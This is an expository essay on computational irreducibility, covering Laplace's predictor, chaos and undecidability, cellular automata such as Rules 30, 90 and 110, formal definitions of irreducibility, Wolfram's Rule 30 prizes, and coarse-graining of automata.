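# Computational irreducibility and the cost of predicting a fully specified system

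## Knowing a system's rules and predicting what it does

A system is computationally irreducible when no method can find its exact state after n steps, for general n, with much less work than going through the steps one by one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named the idea and set it out at length in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). It matters most for fully specified systems, whose rules and starting state the predictor knows exactly, such as a row of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule or a chess program with no random element. Even someone with the whole specification may have no idea what such a system will look like after a million steps. How much work it takes to find out depends on the system and on what the person wants to know. In some cases, knowing what result a system steers towards seems to save a great deal of that work.

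The discussion usually starts from the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, he imagined an intelligence that knew, for one instant, every force in nature and the situation of every being. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for that intelligence if it were also "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". The intelligence therefore needs the capacity to calculate the future as well as knowledge of the laws and the present state.

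Laplace's own example from astronomy shows how much work prediction can take even when the rules are known. Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as the one that astronomers had seen in 1531 and 1607, and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. The earlier appearances were 76 and 75 years apart, so adding the same gaps to 1682 gives 1758 or 1757. Alexis Clairaut wanted a more precise date, so he had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed the comet's path. After what Laplace calls "immense calculations", he predicted that it would pass closest to the sun towards the beginning of April 1759. Both men were predicting the same comet under the same law of gravity, but Clairaut's narrower answer took far more calculation.

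Philosophers make the same distinction between determinism and predictability. Determinism is the thesis that, given how things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that follows. Predictability concerns what someone could work out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Causal Determinism*, the two have no logical connection where human beings and other finite predictors are concerned. A world could follow deterministic laws that nobody in it had the computing power to apply, and some parts of a world without such laws could still be easy to forecast. Bricmont defends Laplace on this ground in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, arguing that our inability to predict some systems shows a limit on forecasters and does not count against determinism.

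The calculation needed to predict a system from its rules is easy to overlook. Alan Turing, one of the founders of the theory of computing, blamed the assumption that whoever learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses his remark as its epigraph. The same assumption is built into standard formal models of knowledge, in which an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience (Halpern and Pucella, *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*). Given a system's rules and starting state, such an agent would already know the system's entire future, without the computation that real predictors have to do.

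### Chaos, undecidability and cost

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, distinguish three obstacles that can prevent someone from predicting a deterministic system's future.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because the starting data are imprecise. One example is a map that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and discards the leading one, so somebody who measured the starting number to twenty binary digits has no information about the value after twenty steps. *Randomness*, a mathematical text, shows that if the starting number is random, no method predicts the observed behaviour of this map better than a coin toss.

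This obstacle disappears for a fully specified system, because the predictor has the exact starting state. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, contrasted the universe with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. In the universe, he wrote, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A discrete-state machine has no differences too small to notice. Changing a single cell or switch may still alter everything that comes after, but an observer can read each cell and switch without error. Computer programs and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, are discrete-state machines.

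Undecidability remains even when the data are perfect. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. The same limit applies to any physical system that can imitate an arbitrary computer, even a very simple one. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a single particle bouncing between fixed walls on a flat table can do this. For any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), they construct a table whose shape carries out the machine's computation. A point on an interval encodes the contents of the machine's memory, curved walls move its reading head, and wavy walls read and write symbols. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever reach a given region or whether its path repeats. The theorem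 applies only to idealised mechanics, because the wavy walls have infinitely many oscillations and nobody could build such a table.

In a passage reprinted in the review *Biological arrow of time* (2024), the physicist Charles Bennett wrote that a chaotic system "exponentially amplifies ignorance of its initial condition", whereas an undecidable one is unpredictable in essential respects "even from total knowledge of the initial condition". In results of this kind, only questions without a time limit are undecidable, such as whether the system will ever reach a given state. Anyone can find out where the computation on the billiard table has got to after a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

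The remaining obstacle is computing time, which can prevent prediction even when the data are exact and a method certainly exists. The Manchester computer that Turing described had about 2^165,000 possible states. A machine with finitely many states, if nobody interferes with it, must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle. Running it until a state recurs therefore answers every question about its future, including whether it will ever do a particular thing, but this might take 2^165,000 steps. Turing wrote that a digital computer could mimic any discrete-state machine, provided it did the calculation "sufficiently quickly".

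Aaronson argues that gaps of this size count as differences in kind, like the difference between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. He gives the example of the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1, which was the largest known prime in 2011. This description picks out exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that is certain to find it within a known maximum number of steps. Yet mathematicians would not call it a known prime, and Aaronson thinks they are right, because nobody has an algorithm that provably finds it efficiently. The state of a fully specified system after a very large number of steps can also be completely determined by a description and still be unknown.

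### Steps, simulation and closed forms

We need a unit to measure how much computation a prediction takes. An example from *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI and rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, can introduce one. A coin lies on a table showing heads, and it turns over after each minute. Which face does it show after a hundred minutes?

A step is one application of the system's rule, in this case one turn of the coin. Simulation is prediction by applying that rule step after step until the time asked about: tails, heads, tails, and so on through a hundred turns. A closed form is a formula that gives the state at step n directly, without computing the steps before it. The coin's closed form is that it shows heads when n is even and tails when n is odd, so it shows heads at minute 100 and tails at minute 37. If n were a thousand digits long, using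 the closed form would mean checking only the last digit, whereas simulation would mean going through all n steps.

Computer scientists express the difference with big O notation, which describes how work grows and ignores the details of the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye define f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that there are positive constants c and n₀ such that |f(n)| ≤ c|g(n)| for every n greater than n₀. If simulating the coin takes five operations to set up and one for each turn, the total is n + 5. This is less than 2n for every n above 5, so with c = 2 and n₀ = 5 the simulation is O(n). Checking whether the last digit is even takes the same number of operations for every n, which is written O(1). A stricter count would include reading n, which has roughly log n digits, but for large n that is still far less work than simulating n turns. A computer that runs twice as fast halves the time, but the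 simulation is still O(n).

Growth rates matter more than constants once n is large. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² operations, which is 10,000 at n = 100. A method that needed 2^n operations would take more than 10^30. Theorists treat polynomial growth, like the first, as efficient and exponential growth, like the second, as hopeless. Aaronson concedes that this convention has silly cases, since an algorithm that takes n^10,000 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001^n steps does not, although the second would be much faster in practice. He defends the convention because such cases have seldom come up in real problems.

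A shortcut is any method that answers a question about the system with much less work than simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye add two qualifications. First, the shortcut and the simulation should be compared on the same kind of machine, because some savings come from the computer rather than the system. Checking whether a string of length l reads the same in both directions takes on the order of l² steps on a Turing machine with one memory tape but only O(l) with two, although a one-tape machine never needs more than the order of the square of the steps that a machine with more tapes takes. Second, a shortcut must work for n in general, because the amount of work needed for one isolated answer means little. A program that only prints "heads" gives the coin's face at minute 100 instantly, and a similar program could be written for any system whose state at that minute somebody had already worked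 out.

### Forecasting from a goal

People can sometimes predict the result a system will reach without using its rule or working out its steps. A passenger whom a friend is driving to the airport can expect to arrive without knowing which way the car will turn at the next junction. According to Yudkowsky, the passenger has to assume that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows enough about the city. More generally, goal attribution describes a system by the result it steers towards and assumes that it has the ability and relevant knowledge to reach that result. Knowledge is a separate assumption from ability because it depends on the surroundings as well as on the system. An excellent planner who has never seen the city and has no map may get the passenger there too late.

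Predicting a system from its goal is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Unlike the closed form for the coin, which gives the state at every minute but requires knowing which face was up at the start, a goal attribution predicts only the outcome and often works without the starting position. It suits optimizers, systems that steer towards one class of outcomes from many different starting points.

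The cases that follow, which run from cellular automata to programs that play chess and Go, bear on two claims about prediction. The first is that someone who knows a system's mechanism exactly can predict its behaviour only by simulating it. This is false as a claim about all systems, since the coin has a closed form, and Wolfram himself calls systems with easy shortcuts "computationally reducible". The serious version is that for some systems, and on his conjecture for most, predicting the exact state after n steps takes about as much computation as producing it. The second claim is that when simulation takes too much computation, attributing a goal to a capable optimizer is the only shortcut to predicting what it will achieve. The drive to the airport makes it hard to deny that goal attribution is a shortcut. Whether it is the only one is contestable, and one other method that did as well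 with little computation would refute the claim. Because the first claim concerns an exact state and the second a result, a system's detailed behaviour could be irreducible while its outcome is easy to predict.

Much disagreement about predictability arises because people are answering different questions or measuring the resources needed for prediction differently. Four things need to be settled for each case.

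1. What question does the predictor ask? Asking for the full state of a system at step n differs from asking about one small part of it, or whether some event ever occurs, or who wins.
2. How precise must the answer be? Halley's window of some months and Clairaut's date in early April are both predictions of the same comet, at very different prices.
3. What does the predictor know beforehand? This includes the rules and the starting state, but also earlier results, and whatever experience stands behind the belief that a driver is competent. In the extreme case the predictor owns a table of all the answers. Aaronson describes one for human conversation, listing every possible exchange up to some length with the next reply beside it. It would be finite, and far too big for the observed universe.
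4. What does the answer cost? The count should cover steps and memory, the way both grow with n, and any work that went into gathering the knowledge under the third heading. It should leave out mere speed of hardware. A modern computer finishes an old machine's program sooner than the old machine does, and as Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the interesting question is whether some other procedure could reach the same result in fewer steps.

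## Rule 30, Rule 110 and the claim that some systems can only be simulated

Wolfram's best-known examples of computational irreducibility are elementary cellular automata, which are about as simple as a fully specified system can be. Each is a row of black or white cells that all update at the same time. A cell's new colour depends on its current colour and the current colours of its left and right neighbours. Drawings usually show the starting row at the top and each later row below the one before it.

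Three cells with two colours each can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. A rule gives the middle cell a new colour for each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing black as 1 and white as 0, listing the patterns from 111 down to 000, and reading the eight new colours as one binary number. The new colours under Rule 30, for instance, are 00011110, which is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30.

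| Left, middle, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the neighbours, which is the same as adding their values (1 for black, 0 for white) and keeping the remainder after division by 2. Under Rule 30, a cell's new colour is its left neighbour XOR (the cell OR its right neighbour), where OR gives black if at least one of the two is black.

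Suppose row 0 is white except for one black cell. The pattern can widen by one cell on each side at every step, so row i has at most 2i + 1 cells that might be black. Simulating as far as row n means updating 3 + 5 + ... + (2n + 1) = n² + 2n cells, which is 1,002,000 updates for row 1,000. Zwirn and Delahaye show that a Turing machine with two tapes can do this in O(n²) steps, by reading the old row from one tape while it writes the new row on the other. Any method that produces all of row n must write down its cells, so a shortcut could reduce the work from about n² steps to about n at best. Finding the colour of one cell has a lower limit of only about log n steps, the time needed to read the digits of n.

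### Rule 90 and Pascal's triangle

Rule 90 has a good shortcut. In Pascal's triangle, each entry is the sum of the two entries above it, and entry k of row t is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t. Rule 90 also adds two cells from the row above, but keeps only the remainder after division by 2. Starting from one black cell, it therefore produces Pascal's triangle with odd entries black and even entries white. If we number the cells from the centre, with negative numbers on the left, the cell at position 2k − t in row t is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd. The cells between those positions are white.

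Row 5 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1. The odd entries are at k = 0, 1, 4 and 5, so the black cells should be at positions −5, −3, 3 and 5. Simulation gives the same result. The black cells are at −1 and 1 in row 1; −2 and 2 in row 2; −3, −1, 1 and 3 in row 3; −4 and 4 in row 4; and −5, −3, 3 and 5 in row 5.

The binomial coefficients become enormous, but there is no need to compute them. By a theorem of Édouard Lucas, C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k stands in a place where t also has a 1. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so C(5, k) is odd when k is 000, 001, 100 or 101 and even when k is 010 or 011. Nersissian (2026) uses the same digit test in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* to write formulas for several automata.

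The shortcut saves a lot of computation for distant rows. Reaching row 1,000,000 by simulation takes about 10^12 cell updates. In binary, 1,000,000 has twenty digits, seven of which are 1s, so we can find the colour of any cell in that row by comparing two twenty-digit strings. We can also tell that the row has exactly 2^7 = 128 black cells, since each of those seven 1s may be present in k or absent from it. Both results are exact and require only the rule and the starting row.

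### One extra term in Rule 30

The shortcut works because patterns in Rule 90 add, meaning that the pattern grown from two black cells is the XOR of the patterns grown from each cell alone. Rule 30 lacks this property. Under Rule 30, a single black cell becomes 111 in the next row. If patterns added, two adjacent black cells would give the XOR of 111 and a copy shifted by one place, which is 1001. Rule 30's table instead gives 1101.

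Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, traces Rule 30's apparent lack of shortcuts to a single term. If p, q and r are the values of the left, middle and right cells, the new value under Rule 30 is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts. In the column next to the centre of Rule 150's pattern, the nth cell, counting the starting row as the first, is black exactly when the binary form of n ends in an odd number of zeros. Checking this takes about log n operations. For Rule 30, according to Wolfram, the expression for several steps at once gets more complicated, with no sign of a simplification that would save work.

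The first rows of Rule 30 are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. Some parts of the pattern are easy to predict. Any diagonal parallel to one of the edges eventually repeats, and Nersissian gives exact formulas for some of the diagonals on the right. The colour of the cell seven places in from the right-hand edge repeats every 32 rows. It is white in row 0, so it is also white in row 1,000,000, because 1,000,000 is a multiple of 32.

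The centre column meets a new diagonal in every row, so each row would need a new formula. If the right-hand edge is diagonal 1, the centre cell of row n is on diagonal n + 1. Nersissian proves that the period of diagonal m is at least about m/2, but gives no bound on the computation needed to work out the formulas. The left side of the pattern looks more regular. Wolfram found a boundary there between order and disorder that drifted left by about 0.252 cells per step over roughly the first 100,000 steps. If that continues, a little more than a third of each row is regular. Skipping a fixed fraction of the cells would reduce the constant in front of n², but the work would still grow as n². Describing Rule 30 by a goal does not help predict it either, since it has no apparent class of outcomes that it reaches from many different starting rows.

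Wolfram has also looked for regularities in the centre column. He ran statistical tests, tried to train a neural network to predict the cells, and searched through classes of simple programs for one that would expose a pattern. He found none. For many years his company's programming language used Rule 30 on a finite row as its source of random numbers.

This is some evidence that no shortcut exists, but appearances have misled people about other automata. Wolfram describes one with four colours, code 150898, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then settles on one colour for at least a million. He also describes an automaton with a hidden shortcut. It generates the powers of 3 in base 6, one per row, with each new digit depending only on the digit above it and that digit's right-hand neighbour. The rows look irregular. Simulation reaches 3^n in n multiplications by 3,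 while repeated squaring (3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and so on) takes about log n multiplications. The numbers are long, so the total saving depends on having a fast way to multiply them, but the picture alone gives no reason to expect any saving.

### Wolfram's argument from equal sophistication

Wolfram's main argument for irreducibility rests on universality, not on failed searches for shortcuts. He first set it out in full in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985), starting from the observation that a prediction is itself a computation that a physical computer must carry out. A shortcut is possible when the predictor's computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. But a universal system, given a suitable starting state, can carry out any computation that any computer can. Wolfram argued that such a system can have no general shortcut, because a computer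 can find the outcome of its own evolution only by following it through. He also proposed that irreducibility is common in physics and that many systems have it without being universal.

In 2002 Wolfram based the argument on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of equivalent sophistication. If so, human mathematicians and their computers would have no general advantage over a system like Rule 30. Wolfram counts repetitive patterns and nested ones, such as Rule 90's, as simple and always reducible, and concludes that practically everything else is irreducible.

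Mathematicians have proved that universal systems exist, that Rule 110 is one of them, and that some questions about the unlimited future of such systems, such as whether a pattern will eventually die out, are undecidable. But the Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture, and it is probably worded too loosely to prove as it stands. Wolfram expects Rule 30 to be universal, but nobody has proved it.

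The principle also doesn't establish the conclusion about prediction, because two systems may be able to carry out exactly the same computations but need very different amounts of time for them. Wolfram himself noted in 1985 that the resources different computers use can differ by a polynomial, as n² and n^1.5 do. So the principle could be true even if some program computed row n of Rule 30 in about n^1.5 operations. To support the conclusion, the principle would have to cover speed as well as what a system can compute.

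### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye tried to state the claim precisely enough for mathematicians to prove or refute it. They started from the intuitive version, in which the only way to reach the nth state is to go through all the states before it. Taken literally, this is too strict. A program could compute every row with black and white exchanged and switch the colours back only at the end. It would never produce the automaton's own intermediate rows, so it would count as a counterexample to irreducibility, although it saves no work.

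They also did not want a requirement about speed alone, that no program can compute every row in fewer than about n² steps. They think irreducibility should mean that a predictor has to follow roughly the same path as the system. A method can skip the earlier results without taking much less work. People long assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without the earlier digits, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it in base 2. Wolfram estimates that this still takes effort at least on the order of n.

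Zwirn and Delahaye also considered two existing measures of complexity and rejected both. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, which doesn't tell us how long the program takes to run. If an automaton counted as irreducible whenever row n was always more complex than the number n by some fixed amount, some easily predicted automata would pass the test. Rule 254, for example, starts from one black cell and adds a black cell on each side at every step, so row n is a block of 2n + 1 black cells. Row n of Rule 30 also has a short description, "apply Rule 30 n times", however long that takes to carry out.

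Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time the shortest program for a string takes to print it. Zwirn and Delahaye tried requiring the depth of row n to be on the order of n² for infinitely many n. This fails for questions with one-bit answers. The centre cell of row n is either black or white, and a tiny program can print either answer immediately, even if finding the right one took a very long computation. The shortest program may also differ for each n, whereas irreducibility concerns whether one program can produce all the rows faster than simulation can.

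Their own definition has three parts.

1. A simulating machine is a Turing machine that, given n, writes rows 1, 2, 3 and so on in order until it reaches row n. It is efficient if no other simulating machine is faster by more than a constant factor. Call its running time T(n).
2. An approximation of a simulating machine writes some other data r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ in order. A single fixed program P must be able to turn each rᵢ into the true row i, and must do so in much less than T(i)/i steps, which is the average time that the efficient machine spends on each row.
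3. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every Turing machine that computes row n for all n is an approximation of a simulating machine.

The program that keeps negatives seems a natural example of an approximation, with P swapping the colours. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if an automaton is irreducible in this sense, no Turing machine that computes all its rows can be faster than the efficient simulating machine by more than a constant factor. Any machine M that computes every row is an approximation by definition, so we can modify it to run P after each rᵢ and write down the true row i. The result is a simulating machine. It runs P n times, and each run takes much less than 1/n of T(n), so the modification adds very little time. No simulating machine can be faster than the efficient one by more than a constant factor, so neither can M.

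This makes precise the claim that having to follow the system's path rules out a gain in speed. But it is a conditional result, and the difficulty lies in showing that some actual automaton satisfies the condition. The authors list Rule 30, Rule 110, n! and the nth prime as candidates, and prove irreducibility for none of them. (Their table of automata puts Rule 90 both among the rules with a direct method and among those with none known, where they seem to have meant Rule 30.)

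The time limit on P was also too strict. For Rule 30, T(n)/n is about n, and row n has up to 2n + 1 cells, so a program with much less than n steps could not write out the row. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, loosened the limit to a constant multiple of the fastest machine's running time divided by n, and allowed the intermediate data to differ from one n to another. He also separated strong irreducibility, where the condition holds for every n, from a weaker kind, where it holds for infinitely many n. An example of the weaker kind is a function that equals 1 at every even number and takes the values of a strongly irreducible function at the odd ones. For the weaker kind, he could prove only that any given program fails to beat simulation at infinitely many n, rather than at all large n.

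Zwirn's revision assumes that each function has a fastest program, at least up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no such program, because for every program that computes them there is a much faster one. These functions were constructed artificially, and Zwirn excludes them. Ten years later, in *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) still described it as an open problem whether any function is computationally irreducible.

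### What theorems about Rule 110 and universal machines cover

Much more is known about Rule 110. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that it is universal. Its pattern contains distinct structures that keep their shape, and Cook arranges them in the starting row so that together they simulate another system already known to be universal. Wolfram thinks it implausible that the same method could work on Rule 30, where he sees no such structures.

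Universality means that someone can encode any program and its input in a starting row of Rule 110 and read off the result from later rows. A shortcut that worked for every starting row might still not speed up these programs, because in Cook's construction the automaton could need exponentially more steps than the program it was simulating. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the slowdown need only be polynomial. It follows that the problem of finding the colour of a given cell of Rule 110 after t steps, given the starting row, is P-complete.

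P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so if many processors working in parallel could do it in a time that grew only as a power of log t, every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel method. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has ruled it out. P-completeness is therefore good evidence against a dramatic shortcut for Rule 110, but it does not exclude a smaller one, such as a method that takes t^1.5 operations when simulation takes t².

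For universal machines, there is a limit on speedup that does not depend on any unproved assumption. It does not rule out constant-factor speedups, because for any Turing machine there is another that does the same job in, say, a tenth of the steps, apart from the time needed to read the input. Larger speedups are limited by the time hierarchy theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye use for machines with two tapes. If n is now the length of the input, there are problems that some such machine can solve in slightly more than n² log n steps but none can solve in the order of n² steps.

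They combine this with the fact that a good universal machine is slower than the machines it imitates by only a factor of about log n. A universal machine given a program for one of these problems will therefore finish in slightly more than n² log² n steps. If some method sped up the universal machine on all inputs by more than a factor of log² n, the machine would solve the problem in on the order of n² steps, which is impossible. So no method can speed up a universal machine on all inputs by more than a factor of about log² n, which is around 400 for an input a million symbols long, ignoring constants.

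These are worst-case results. The proof of the hierarchy theorem constructs a problem on which every machine below the time limit makes a mistake for at least one input, but such a machine may be right on nearly all the others. The results about Rule 110 likewise concern all starting rows together, including trivial ones such as an all-white row, which stays white forever. Cook's proof uses elaborate starting rows with repeating patterns that extend endlessly to both sides, so it does not show that the run from a single black cell is hard to predict.

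The theorems are even less informative about predicting one cell at one particular time, because its colour may already be stored. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, so anyone can look up the colour of the 700-millionth.

### The Rule 30 prizes

Between the theorems about all starting rows and the trivial case of one stored answer lies the question of a single run continued without end. Wolfram's prize questions are about such a run. In October 2019 he offered a total of $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, starting from one black cell:

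1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often on average?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least O(n) computational effort?

The questions about periodicity and frequency were still open in papers from 2026, and nobody appears to have settled the one about effort.

The most progress has been on periodicity. Running the automaton shows no repetition in the first billion steps, but the column could still start repeating later. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof relies on the fact that a cell's new colour, its old colour and its right neighbour's old colour determine its left neighbour's old colour. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both repeated with period p from some row onwards, every column further left would do the same from that row. But a column far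 enough to the left stays white for more than p steps after that row, then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, so it cannot be repeating. The argument needs two columns, and nobody knows how to make it work with one.

Condrey's September 2026 preprint, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, rules out the simplest kind of repetition, in which a column eventually stays one colour. Condrey shows that for any choice of cells to the right of the centre, exactly one choice of cells to the left keeps the centre constant forever. Unless the whole row is white, that left half contains infinitely many black cells, so no starting row with a finite number of black cells keeps the centre constant. In Rule 90, by contrast, a row with black cells only at positions −1 and 1 keeps the centre white forever. Jen's earlier work had already excluded a column that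 stays black, as Condrey acknowledges. A column that eventually alternates between black and white, or repeats with a longer period, remains possible.

Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones in the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column. If a fair coin decides the colour of every cell in the starting row, the left neighbour is random and independent of the other two cells, so the new cell is equally likely to be black or white, and every later row is random in the same way. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) makes clear that this kind of proof does not carry over to a single black starting cell, which produces one fixed sequence. According to Wolfram, an unequal frequency would perhaps allow only a slight improvement in the constant factor in the work needed for prediction.

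The question about effort is the closest to computational irreducibility. Wolfram's verbal and formal versions differ slightly. Only a method that takes less than O(n) effort would refute the verbal version, but a machine that needs, say, 5n steps would be enough to refute the formula. Wolfram strongly suspects that no method takes less than O(n) effort. A proof of this would also show that the column never becomes periodic, because if it eventually repeated with period p, anyone could find a distant cell with less effort by dividing n by p and looking up the remainder.

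Such a proof would still leave open whether computing the nth cell takes about n operations, about n² or something in between. Wolfram notes that almost all the explicit lower bounds mathematicians can prove for such problems are little more than the log n steps needed to read n. Plain simulation takes about n² operations, and in 2019 he knew of no method whose operation count grew as a lower power of n.

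## Predicting the same automata at lower resolution

The claim that Rule 30 or Rule 110 has no shortcut concerns the exact colours of cells, but forecasters often need much less detail. For example, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. Coarse-graining means replacing groups of detailed states with single summary states and predicting only the summaries. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried it on all 256 elementary automata in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), and gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

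They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a summary map, which assigns one colour to each possible block. Then they looked for a second automaton whose rule the summaries would follow. A map passes only if, for every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing first and then running the second automaton for one step. In one step, a cell can affect only itself and its immediate neighbours, so a block's state after N steps depends only on that block and the blocks on either side. It is therefore enough to check the 2^(3N) possible colourings of those three blocks, which means 64 cases for blocks of two cells and 512 for blocks of three.

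When a map passes the test, the two routes also agree over any larger number of steps, so a forecaster who wants only the summaries can run the second automaton instead. It has 1/N as many cells and takes 1/N as many steps, which divides the work by N². Because this is a constant factor, the work still grows in the same way as the row being predicted gets more distant. A large saving for distant rows requires a second automaton that has a shortcut.

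### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Rule 146 turns a cell black when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. From most starting rows it produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and made the summary cell black only when all three cells were black. The summaries follow Rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

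Suppose three neighbouring blocks are 111 111 110. Under Rule 146, the middle seven cells are 1111110 after one step, the middle five are 11110 after two, and the middle block is 110 after three. That block is not all black, so its summary is white. Summarising the starting blocks first gives black, black and white, and one step of Rule 128 then also turns the middle one white.

They always agree, because three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row. If the first three of the five are 111, the fourth and fifth must also be black, because 110 gives white. If the first three are 100, the fourth must be black to make 001, but then the last three begin with 01, which always gives white. If the first three are 001, the next three begin with 01 and also give white. By the same argument, five black cells can only come from seven, and seven only from nine. After three steps,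 the middle block is therefore all black exactly when all nine starting cells were black, which is also when Rule 128 makes its summary black.

The same kind of summary fails for blocks of two. The rows 100001 and 000000 have the same summary, because each consists of three blocks that are not all black. But two steps of Rule 146 turn the first row into 11, which is all black, and the second into 00, which is not. No rule that uses only the summaries could give both results.

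A forecaster can predict Rule 128 without simulating each step, because a summary cell is black after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side of it were black at the start. The forecaster can therefore work out how long any solid stretch of black will last under Rule 146. The stretch loses one cell at each end on every step, whatever surrounds it, so 3,001 black cells shrink to 1,001 after 1,000 steps and are gone by step 1,501.

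The summary leaves out nearly everything else. Starting from a single black cell, Rule 146 produces the same nested triangles as Rule 90, because the two rules differ only on patterns with adjacent black cells, and adjacent black cells never appear. Every summary cell stays white, as it would if the row had started empty. The summary is little more informative for random starting rows. A block is all black after three steps only if nine particular cells were black at the start, which has a probability of 1 in 512. After six steps, the probability is 1 in 32,768. For a typical row, the summary soon predicts only that no block will be all black, which is correct and takes little computation but gives a forecaster very little information.

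Israeli and Goldenfeld call a difference between two blocks irrelevant if it has no effect on what happens later, so merging the blocks loses nothing about the long run. They call it relevant if the resulting rows can differ forever while their summaries remain identical, as with the single black cell and the empty row. Removing only irrelevant information leaves an automaton as complicated as the original, so the summaries have to discard relevant information to turn a random-looking automaton into a simple one.

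### 240 rules out of 256

No formula gives the right summary map for a rule, so Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for suitable maps. There are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to summarize blocks of N cells in two colours, excluding the two maps that give every block the same colour. That is 65,534 maps for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five. They tried all the two-colour maps for blocks of up to four cells. They also ran a second search that starts by merging two block states and then merges any others the test requires, which can produce summaries in many colours.

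Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Wolfram sorts automata by eye into four classes: those that settle into a uniform state, those that become repetitive or nested, those that look random, and those with localized structures that move and interact. The 240 include rules from all four. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left and right or black and white. Rule 154 belongs to the repetitive or nested class, so the failures were not simply the rules that look most complicated. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that maps for the remaining rules exist and that they lacked the computing power to find them.

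Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to every two-colour summary for blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven alone have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible maps, but the search ran on an ordinary laptop because the program abandons a partly built map as soon as it breaks the test. They found 56 new cases of one elementary rule summarizing another, all with blocks of five or six. In 32 of these, the summarizing rule is Rule 0 or Rule 255, which turn every cell white or black, respectively, in one step. They found no summaries for the 16 difficult rules, and it was still unknown whether those rules have any of this kind.

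Rule 110 has a summary of this sort. It never produces the pattern 01010, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the rows into blocks of five cells and summarized 01010 as black and the other 31 blocks as white. Every summary cell is therefore white from the first update onwards, and the summaries obey Rule 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld present this as an irreducible system with a predictable summary, though they admit that the prediction is trivial. They also assumed that universality implies irreducibility, which nobody has shown under Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition.

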